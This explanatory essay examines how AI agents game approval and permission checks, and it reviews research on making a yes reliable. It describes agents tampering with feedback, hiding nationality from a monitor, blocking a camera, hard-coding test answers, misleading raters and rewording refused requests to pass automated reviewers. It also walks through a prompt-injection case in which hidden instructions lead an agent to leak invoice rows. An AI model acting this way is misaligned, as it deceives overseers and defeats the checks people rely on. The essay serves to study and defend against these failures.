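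In *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, Pace couldn't decide which of the four effects describes power. People agree more with their boss, and some do so to win favour, which looks adversarial. But a well-meaning manager may notice that people agree more when she stands up and speaks forcefully, and conclude that she has become a better communicator. Pace first called power adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again, and he invited readers to argue that it was extremal.

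Distinguishing found approval from made approval resolves part of this. A manager who searches her records for meetings that ended in agreement is selecting. If she raises her voice to get agreement, she is causing it, whatever her motives. A yes-man who agrees because she rewards agreement is exploiting her. Her power seems to belong in both the causal and adversarial categories because both people are optimizing, and the taxonomy doesn't specify whose optimization to classify.

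Pace also found it hard to separate regressional from extremal cases. Shared training and an exact copy involve the same kind of error to very different degrees, and he drew the line at the edge of normal human experience. For approvals, the line depends on what the director has checked. If she had tested the head on twenty-page requests as well as three-page ones, she would have known about the high miss rate and treated it as ordinary error.

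Besides objecting to the regressional category, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the taxonomy mixes statistical relations with agents, so nobody can easily show that the four categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. Its author had come to accept this as the best we can realistically do, but still thought the adversarial category was too broad. One suggested division separates rewards that are highest in the wrong place from rewards that point the wrong way locally. For example, an agent that was learning to cross a room walked straight out of bounds, because it lost less reward by ending the attempt than by going on. Similarly, a storage agent that loses points for every refusal might stop asking.

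Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had acknowledged in their paper that the adversarial category was less clear than the rest. His later work, which traces failures among several agents back to the single-agent mechanisms, had cleared up less of the confusion than he had hoped, he added. He largely conceded that the category needs dividing.

### Two rival schemes

*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, by Mateusz, presents a scheme from the research group Convergence Analysis that sorts failures by what the person in charge got wrong. That person may be wrong about which things affect which (structure), the form of the relation (function), or how random variation is distributed (randomness). Their understanding may also have been wrong from the start, become outdated, or been right until their own action made it wrong.

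This last division is useful in the case of the tired head. If her ordinary work wore her out, the director's understanding of her is out of date. If the agent's constant prompts did it, the director's own approval rule caused the problem, and changing the rule could solve it. The original taxonomy calls both cases extremal. The scheme is worse at separating an agent that picks a lenient head from one that lies about a backup. It classes both as errors of structure, because in each case the director has overlooked a way for the agent to get a yes regardless of merit, even though only the head who was lied to is misinformed.

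Kai Fronsdal's *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) separates how the relation between proxy and goal breaks from whether an agent with other goals is exploiting it. It describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, *tampering* and *generalization*. The last two involve a change in the causes that link proxy and goal, made by the optimizing agent in tampering and by something else in generalization. Any of the four can occur through honest optimization or an adversary.

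Fronsdal measures how well a small step that improves the proxy also improves the goal, using the cosine of the angle between their directions of steepest improvement. Suppose the agent can adjust two things that raise approval equally. One also raises merit, and the other doesn't affect it. The angle is 45 degrees and the cosine is 0.71. A value below 1 indicates a regressional effect, and a stretch of negative values indicates an extremal one. Switching to a more lenient head gives a value of 0, because merit doesn't change. By Fronsdal's formal condition this also counts as tampering, since the choice of head affects approval but not merit, even though the agent hasn't changed the head.

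For approval cases, Fronsdal's separation of mechanisms from motives is a clear improvement, and it sensibly classifies the case of logs hidden among dull duplicates. Neither scheme replaces the original distinction between choosing a case and changing it, which the director needs to decide whether to examine how the agent picks its approvers or what it tells them. Fronsdal also leaves open whether honest and adversarial optimization can always be told apart. The director has the same difficulty with two agents that both exploit her rule when only one has logs to hide.

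## Can training remove the incentive to manufacture approval?

The director's tests can catch an agent that has won approval improperly, but by then the agent has learned that doing so earns reward. A developer might prefer to train the agent so that it gains nothing from improper approval. The safety examples and filters that Williams and colleagues tried didn't achieve this, because the chatbot still earned its reward by pleasing users. Four other methods change either how hard the agent searches for approval or which approvals count in training.

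### Choosing at random from the better requests

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits the search. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, illustrates the failure she had in mind with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

Suppose clerks used to write the deletion requests, and the agent can imitate the full range of what they wrote. It ranks these ordinary requests by predicted approval, then submits one at random from the top tenth instead of always choosing the best.

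Let $D(a)$ be the probability that a clerk would submit request $a$, and let $q$ be the fraction the agent keeps. The agent's own probability, $Q(a)$, is zero for requests outside the top fraction and at most $D(a)/q$ for those inside it. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{E_D[c]}{q}.$$

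For example, suppose that one in a thousand of the clerks' requests destroys records that cost 20,000 dollars to replace, and the rest do no harm. The clerks then cause an average of 20 dollars of harm per request. An agent that keeps only the top tenth of these requests causes an average of at most 200 dollars per request, which happens if all the destructive requests are in that tenth and make up one in a hundred of it. An agent that always submits the top request might pick a destructive one every time, causing 20,000 dollars of harm per request.

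Taylor also proved that no rule can do better without knowing which requests cause harm. If all the harm might come from any single request, the only way to guarantee that it stays within ten times the clerks' level is to make no request more than ten times as likely as before. Of the rules that meet this limit, quantilization gets the highest predicted approval. Developers more often penalize drift from a starting model, but this limits drift only on average, and Kwa and colleagues found that heavy-tailed errors can defeat it.

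Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilization to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random choice is probably safe even if one can't vouch for any particular apple. In the earlier pool of 1,000 requests with rare misleading folder names, the top request had an expected merit of just under 1, while a random pick from the top tenth has an expected merit of about 1.2. But if there are no misleading names, the top request averages 2.29 and the random pick is still about 1.2, so picking at random loses nearly half the merit. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post, concludes that under some assumptions quantilization is worthwhile only if some fairly common actions do much better than the average one, and that otherwise the agent should just imitate.

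Quantilization therefore weakens regressional and extremal Goodhart and keeps rare kinds of manipulation rare, but it doesn't help with common kinds. If one in ten requests from clerks leaves out the contracts, and those requests are the most likely to be approved, an agent that chooses from the top tenth will leave out the contracts every time.

The limit also weakens when the agent applies it step by step. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, and a clerk would take each with a probability of one in ten, completing the plan one time in a thousand. If each step ranks in the top tenth when it comes up, the agent is certain to take all three. Applying the method to whole plans would keep the chance at one in a hundred or less, but the agent would need a good model of everything a clerk might do over several weeks.

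A simple substitute is to draw ten requests from a model that imitates clerks and submit the one with the highest predicted approval. A request can be submitted only if it is among the ten, so no request becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the imitating model. By the same reasoning, the limit for the best of 60,000 answers in the experiment by Gao and colleagues was 60,000 times, which is too high to restrict much. It is less clear how to train a model to behave this way without drawing extra drafts. One participant in a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, called training a quantilizer an open problem.

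### Asking about an action the agent doesn't take

Under quantilization, a manipulative request still gets a high score. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tried to stop manipulation from affecting the scores that matter. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current probabilities. It carries out one and asks a person to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

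Suppose the agent can either archive a folder or send the department head a flattering note. She would honestly rate archiving at 1 and the note at 0, but receiving the note puts her in such a good mood that she adds 5 to her next rating. In ordinary training she rates the action the agent has just taken, so archiving gets 1, the note gets 5, and the agent learns to send notes. The table shows what happens when the agent draws the action it takes and the action she rates separately.

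| Action carried out | Action she rates | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Archive | 1 |
| Archive | Note | 0 |
| Note | Archive | 6 |
| Note | Note | 5 |

If the agent chooses each action half the time, archiving gets an average rating of 3.5 and the note gets 2.5. More generally, if it sends the note with probability $p$, the averages are $1 + 5p$ and $5p$. Her good mood raises both equally, so archiving is always one point ahead. The same is true of an action that passes the next question to a more lenient head, because her leniency raises every rating by the same amount.

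The director could get a similar effect by having the head rate every action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would have to wait for each answer. With decoupled approval, the head can answer later. However, this works only for training and can't replace a permission check, because the head hasn't rated the action the agent takes.

The method can fail if an action raises only its own rating. Suppose the note says that people find such notes helpful, which adds 5 to the head's rating of notes but doesn't change her rating of archiving. If the agent sends the note with probability $p$, archiving averages 1 and the note averages $5p$. Training therefore favours the note if the agent already sends it more than 20% of the time, and makes it rarer if the agent sends it less often than that. Uesato and colleagues call actions like this *self-aggrandizing*, and they suspect that their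 method could still work if an agent seldom chose them. They prove their results only for influence that adds the same amount to every rating. No method works against every kind of influence, because an action might make the head give everything a 5, and her ratings would then contain no information.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, which the agent could corrupt by pushing or throwing the blocks. The approver was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so it judged actions well, but it did not check for tampering.

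| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
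| Ordinary reinforcement learning with protected feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The better decoupled agent disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, the same rate as an agent whose feedback the blocks could not affect and which therefore had no reason to touch them. But most of the improvement came from a change shared by all four approval agents. They sought approval only at the current step, so they had no reason to walk over to the blocks in order to tamper later. Decoupling addressed tampering with blocks they happened to pass. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, although Uesato and colleagues report little variation except in ordinary reinforcement learning.

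The detector failed in a similar way to the filters in the chatbot experiment. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling and quantilization can be used together. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves as an open question whether doing so would allow a stronger guarantee.

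### Rewarding one step at a time

Looking only one step ahead did much of the work in that experiment, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a method around it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action at step $i$ only with

$$r_i + A_i,$$

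where $r_i$ is the immediate reward and $A_i$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what actually happens.

Suppose that in spring the storage agent can either sort files, which earns 1 immediately, or persuade the head that old records are clutter, which earns nothing until June, when she approves a bad deletion and the agent earns 3. Ordinary training credits persuasion with 3 and sorting with 1, so the agent learns to persuade her. Under MONA, the approval in June never counts towards what the agent did in spring. Instead, the overseer judges both options in spring. If she thinks sorting will be worth another 1 later and persuasion nothing, sorting gets 2 and persuasion gets 0.

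But suppose that in June the agent falsely tells the overseer that a verified backup exists, which raises her approval of the same step from 0 to 2. The agent gets the 2 immediately, so it learns to lie. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but does have an incentive to control the approval of its current action, for example by making a human rater expect good results.

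MONA therefore blocks causal and adversarial Goodhart when they take several steps, such as a plan that first tires the approver, but it does nothing about a single persuasive message. Most RLHF already rates one answer at a time, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained learned to mislead people within one answer. A developer also has to decide what counts as a step. If a forty-message conversation gets one rating at the end, the model can learn to use all forty messages to raise that rating. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

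MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as sets of tests that all had the same answer, and to write programs that did little more than pass them. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

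In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues set up the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. One teacher earned 61,468 dollars a year and spent 61,113. The rewritten text presented these figures as a strength when the application called her Welsh and as a cause for concern when it called her English. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

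This plan starts with a slanted summary that influences a later decision, much like a storage request that leaves out the contracts. The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. When the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, the model still hid nationality in the tone, perhaps because earlier safety training had made it less likely to mention nationality openly.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but MONA agents didn't. Training with MONA also removed the behavior from an agent that started with it.

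### What MONA costs and what it assumes

A MONA agent can't learn a brilliant plan that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016, which baffled top players at first but turned out to be excellent. MONA would probably not have learned it. But if the overseer's approval correctly reflects how well she could carry on from each point herself, a MONA agent will earn at least as much reward as she would.

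Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the models of early 2025 because they considered those models too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to need it. That advice is harder to accept now. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that current agents often cheat, for example by hard-coding answers to the tests that check their work, and sometimes mention the instructions against cheating while they cheat. However, hard-coding an answer may take only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA wouldn't prevent it.

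The overseer must also judge the plan without using its results. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the outcome served as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. A better forecaster can cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and lead the overseer to approve a trick she hasn't seen.

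This conflicts with the proposal in *RLHS* to collect ratings in hindsight. Hindsight ratings would reward an agent for arranging an outcome that looks good. Farquhar and colleagues prefer ratings based on foresight, with other methods to catch individual deceptive messages. That seems reasonable for an agent that acts over several weeks, but less so for a chatbot that gives one piece of advice.

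MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will never carry out a harmful multi-step plan. An overseer might approve a newsletter about tidy drives because it looks harmless, and the agent could then benefit from its effects in June. But the agent would have found this opportunity by accident, which Farquhar and colleagues consider much less dangerous than searching for it.

In most of the grid experiments, the approval came from a perfect judge. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced that judge with a learned one. One classifier predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to the camera trick, and the difference between their predictions served as the approval.

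| Training | Used the camera trick | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released. Heath's own agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The best run had 1,536 steps, enough for about thirty full-length attempts of 50 steps each. An agent that rarely pushes even one box into the hole is unlikely to discover how to block a camera and score twice. Heath describes the result as a failure to learn the task, so it is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

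### Leaving changes in the person out of the reward

MONA gives no credit for anything that happens after the current step. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the later rewards but leave out the part that the agent earned by changing the person. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to damage on purpose, as with someone's political beliefs. The agent's score for action $a$ is

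$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the state the delicate part would have been in if the agent had taken some default action $\bar a$ instead.

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but someone is blocking the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, which makes it worth 0, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. It doesn't try to keep the person where they are, but it gains nothing by moving them.

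For the storage agent, the delicate part is the head's preferences. In the spring campaign example, ordinary training on her approval in June would credit the agent with the +3 that the deletion was worth to her by then. A path-specific objective uses the +0.5 it would have been worth without the campaign, or the −1 it was worth in January if the developer freezes her preferences then. In either case, the campaign doesn't change the deletion's score, so running it is wasted effort.

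To calculate that score, the developer has to know which parts of the world are delicate, how the agent's actions affect the reward through them, and how they would have changed without the agent. Experiments generally can't show the last of these once effects unfold over several steps, because the score combines an office where the agent ran its campaign with a head who never saw it, and no real office contains both. Developers therefore need a simulation or further assumptions about the causes. A poor estimate still removes the incentive to change the head's preferences, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the agent does, but it may score deletions by preferences she would never have had.

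Removing the incentive doesn't always prevent the change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried the method on a simulated recommendation system in which users grew fonder of whatever topics it showed them. Users' tastes drifted more slowly than with ordinary training, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate, but tastes drifted even when the system picked topics at random. The method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. The researchers suggest that political preferences may be stable because people already face influences from many directions, but add that this is hard to prove and would be false if the articles a user found most interesting also radicalized him.

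A more basic objection is that every useful conversation changes the person, as when the tax rule corrected the head's mistaken reason for keeping the files. If her beliefs count as delicate, the agent's score depends on what she would have said without reading the rule, which is no, so the agent gains nothing by informing her. If her beliefs don't count as delicate, the agent gets credit for correcting her mistake, but also for telling her falsely that a backup exists. Both messages affect her approval through her beliefs, so removing that path removes the reason to inform her along with the reason to deceive her.

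A developer could treat only the head's preferences as delicate, where they can be separated from her beliefs. The developer could also reward the agent directly for accurate messages, checked against the files. This would give the agent a reason to inform the head again, and the method wouldn't penalize it for changing her mind along the way. But someone would then have to define accuracy, including which true facts the agent may leave out. The objection therefore applies most strongly to an assistant whose main job is to explain things, and less to a recommendation system whose clicks a developer can score with a frozen model of the user's tastes.

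Path-specific objectives address causal Goodhart, but they don't stop an agent from seeking approval it can get without changing anyone. For example, the agent can take its request to the most lenient head or wait until the evening to ask.

### When the approver is simply wrong

Suppose the head overrates deleting any folder labelled "duplicates" by 2 points, and the agent has done nothing to encourage this. One such folder holds the only copies of some live contracts. Deleting it has a merit of −1, but she rates it at 1. Deleting a folder of old drafts has a merit of 0.5, and she rates that correctly.

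Under decoupled approval, both ratings rise by the same amount, so the contracts stay half a point ahead. If she is the overseer under MONA, her forecast contains the same mistake. A path-specific objective scores the deletions by the ratings she would have given if the agent had left her alone, which are again 1 and 0.5. Quantilization only limits how often the agent benefits. If one ordinary request in fifty has this fault, an agent that chooses at random from the top tenth could submit such requests up to one time in five.

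The experiments mostly left this problem out. The approver in the apple world had learned from the true rewards, and in the grid Farquhar and colleagues started from perfect approval and added random noise, which doesn't favour any one kind of action. Uesato and colleagues say they assume accurate approval. But real raters have consistent tastes, such as a preference for agreement. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't fix sycophancy, because an agreeable answer gets its high rating in a single step.

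## Can better ways of asking make a yes more reliable?

The director can also change the procedure for getting permission without changing the agent's training. The agent will still gain from an easy yes, but it may have fewer ways to get one.

### Who answers, and what a refusal does

When the agent could ask any of twenty heads, a yes had an evidential weight of about 1. When it could ask only one head, whom it hadn't chosen, the weight was 5.3. The director can bring the weight back up to 5.3 by naming an approver in advance or drawing one at random.

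If the director names one head to answer requests, she can pick someone who knows the files and whose past decisions look sound. But an agent that brings every request to the same person can learn over time which faults that person overlooks. Drawing a head at random for each request makes this harder, as long as the agent doesn't know who will answer when it writes the request. The draw should therefore come after the agent has submitted its final wording. A random draw may also pick someone without the right expertise, such as a head of marketing who knows nothing about tax records. If the director draws only from heads who know those records, there may be just two or three of them.

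Neither method works if a refused request gets a new draw each time it comes back, because the agent can again go from head to head until someone approves. A refusal therefore has to stay on record and count against later versions of the same request. An agent could disguise a repeat by renaming the folder or splitting the batch into four, so the director should match requests by the files they affect, not by their wording. If there is a good reason to ask again, such as a contract that has expired since the refusal, the request can go back to the head who refused it, with the change marked.

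### What a second approver adds

Suppose two heads each approve 93% of acceptable requests and 31% of unacceptable ones, as in the first section. The value of a second answer depends on how often they err on the same requests and on how the director uses that answer.

| Overlap between the two heads' errors | Weight if both must say yes | Weight if one yes is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 1.9 |
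| Half of the variance | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Complete | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If the two heads err independently and both must agree, the weights of their approvals multiply, which raises the chance that the deletion is acceptable from 50% to 90%. If they share half of the variance in their errors, the chance is 84%. If they make identical errors, the second approval adds no information and the chance stays at 75%.

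The right-hand column shows why a second head should be able to block a request the first approved, but never approve one the first refused. If the agent can take a refused request to another head and use her yes, two independent heads are worse than one. But if both must approve, independent heads would together approve only 87% of the acceptable requests. The director could save effort by sending the second head a random sample of the requests the first approved, without revealing the first answer.

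The average overlap can be misleading when an agent optimizes for approval. Suppose every head in the company overlooks the same fault, and one unacceptable request in ten has it. Then at least 10% of unacceptable requests get through no matter how many heads must agree, so the weight of a unanimous yes can't exceed 10. If the agent learns to recognize this fault and submits no other unacceptable requests, the weight is at most 1.

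The best recent measurements of overlap come from language models acting as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies on pairs of answers. Each model picked the better answer 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that level, a second judge repeats about 60% of the first one's mistakes, compared with about 8% if they erred independently. The standard formula for the effective number of independent judges is

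$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. For two judges with a correlation of 0.56 it gives 1.28. (This describes how much information their votes contain about an average error rate, and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges on a test of logical inference. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. By the same measure, human annotators on three datasets were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. People may therefore be a better source of second opinions than another model, although those annotators didn't share a boss, which could make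 their judgments less independent.

More varied judges don't always make a panel's verdict more accurate. In the study by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, the leading models shared few errors with small open models, whose average accuracy was only 66%. A mixed panel of eleven models contained far more independent information than the three leading models, but its majority was right slightly less often (91.5% of the time, against 93.3%).

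Two matching answers may mean that a request is good or that both reviewers have the same bias. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, keeps a probability for each explanation and updates both as new judgements arrive. To tell which explanation is right, the director needs some cases where she knows the answer. She could have an auditor open a few dozen approved folders before the agent deletes them and look for faults that both heads missed.

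### A screen that shows the consequence

Two careful reviewers will still approve a bad request if the fault lies in an earlier step that neither can see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into its report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user has approved the recipient and the agent is allowed to send files.

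They tested four ways of presenting such requests. The plainest gave a short description, and the second added the exact details of the action. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full chronological log. The fourth, a new screen, contained the same facts as the log, but it quoted the user's restriction, listed the exact file and recipient, and included a short statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It gave no verdict, and the user could open the events behind the statement.

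Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version, made 12 decisions each, or 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Weight of a yes | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.67 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 2.08 | 23 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 2.69 | 39 seconds |
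| New screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.55 | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and it's uncertain whether organizing those facts helped further. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new screen than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

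The drop in approvals of harmless requests matters more when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people approve each kind at the same rates as in the study. Replacing the plain prompt with the new screen would then block about 3 more unsafe requests and 58 more harmless ones. The rates would probably change, though, because people who almost never see a violation tend to stop looking for one.

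The new screen takes its facts from a separate monitor's record of what the agent did, not from the agent's own account. This should help against slanted requests, since the storage agent could no longer leave the contracts out. But the reviewer now has to trust the monitor. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported too little evidence to judge the other 6. Nobody has tested whether people would notice a wrong summary. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the new screen, the same number as with the log.

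### Rules written in advance

A user could also decide in advance, while she is rested and before the agent has framed the question. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in the simulated-day experiment mentioned earlier. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

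One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the user. The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Permission design | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach carried out |
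|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 40% | 40% |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 46% | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The rules failed mainly because they settled little in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide when the assistant asked for approval. Users had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that the assistant carried out under the rules.

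People with rules approved a larger share of the overreach they saw, even though fewer prompts should have left them more attention for each one. This could be partly because cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, leaving the more permissive people to answer. That can't explain everything, because even if we count every action blocked by a rule as a refusal, 60% of the overreach went ahead, compared with 40% when people approved each action. Perhaps having rules made people feel that anything reaching them was probably fine. Yan's data can't show the reason, but they suggest that tiredness from too many prompts isn't the only problem.

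Some overreach may be welcome. All 31 people whose rules led the assistant to ask whether it could call the airport said yes, and some may have been glad of the call. But people also approved things they had ruled out earlier. Before the simulation, they had answered "never" to questions matching 56 of the overreaching actions they were later asked to approve, and they approved 24 of these. They were calmer when they gave the earlier answers but could consider the details when they gave the later ones, so it isn't obvious which better reflect what they wanted.

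A rule helps if it settles whether the agent may act. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", though it would have blocked every private-information action in the simulation without hurting the task. Participants couldn't have known in advance that the task would be unaffected. The director knows more about her company's files, and a rule such as "never delete a folder containing a live contract" would give the agent no reason to seek her approval for those deletions.

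Yan suggests that software could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions. For example, it could propose allowing all messages to one recipient after the user has approved several. This would reduce prompts, but an agent with aims of its own could send harmless messages until the user accepts the rule.

### Replacing the person with a model

Automated reviewers don't get tired, and Anthropic's blocked far more planted dangerous commands than its human testers did. OpenAI introduced a similar reviewer for its coding agent Codex in April 2026, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex normally works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate agent now judges its requests to act outside it. In a typical 10,000 actions, 720 go to the reviewer, which refuses seven. Codex finds a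 safer route after four of those refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three. Sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than before.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, and 9.7% of invented ones in which an overeager agent did something harmful. The ratio of these rates gives its yes a weight of about 10. This overstates the reviewer's reliability because it treats whatever users approved as acceptable. People approve nearly everything in such tools, so agreeing with them is a weak test.

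The reviewer's yes is also a new proxy, and the agent can learn how to get it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent built to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. After a refusal, Codex gets the reviewer's reasons, which help it find a safer method but could also help it reword the same action. If each rewording had an independent one-in-ten chance of passing, at least one of twenty would pass 88% of the time, though a reviewer that recognizes a danger once will often recognize it again. Codex stops after repeated refusals, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

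Limits on retries don't help if the agent learned during training to get past the reviewer, as the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained did with a filter model. A reviewer may also miss an agent's ordinary mistakes if the two models have similar blind spots.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, object that an input that tricks an agent may also trick the model guarding it. The evidence is mixed. Trębacz and colleagues found cases where testers misled their reviewer model into approving commands. Apollo Research, a safety company, designed attacks on Anthropic's reviewer, which still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its agents with hidden instructions succeeded when the reviewer was on. But fewer than one in a thousand succeeded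 when it was off, so the test shows little about the reviewer.

A model can't consent on someone's behalf, even if it predicts her answer correctly. Wang and colleagues describe a system that predicts users' decisions with 85% accuracy, and they recommend using such tools to draft rules for people to edit. Where users accept 97% of prompts, a program that always said yes would predict their decisions correctly 97% of the time, so such accuracy is weak evidence that a model can spot a bad request.

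A compromise is to let the model handle clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Sending cases to a person works only if that person decides well. In Yan's automated-review group, the model sent all seven overreaching actions to the user, and users approved nearly half of them.

### What current products offer

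Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit which files or services an agent could access, 15 asked for approval during a task and 14 accepted written rules. They found none that relied on a model alone to judge whether an action matched the user's intent, and took this as evidence that human participation is indispensable. Their argument is already weaker, because Anthropic made automated review the default for many Claude Code users in August and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps.

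An agent's permissions also tend to expand. Each click on "always allow" adds to them, and Wang and colleagues found only two products that supported narrowing them again.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. Users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control. In the Claude chatbot, an action marked "Needs approval" sometimes went ahead without a prompt. Claude created an email draft this way and, when asked why, said it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser. Codex was better in this respect because it had a visible switch for automated review, but the switch applied to every tool in a session.

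In most of these products the approver is the user, so the agent can't choose a more lenient one. It can still influence when the user sees a request, how the request is worded and how often it is repeated. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner also reviewed, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

A product can also limit the harm from a mistaken yes. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. The storage agent could move approved files to a cheap archive for ninety days before deleting them. A head who approved the wrong folder when tired could then discover the mistake in time to restore the files, provided someone needed them within the ninety days.
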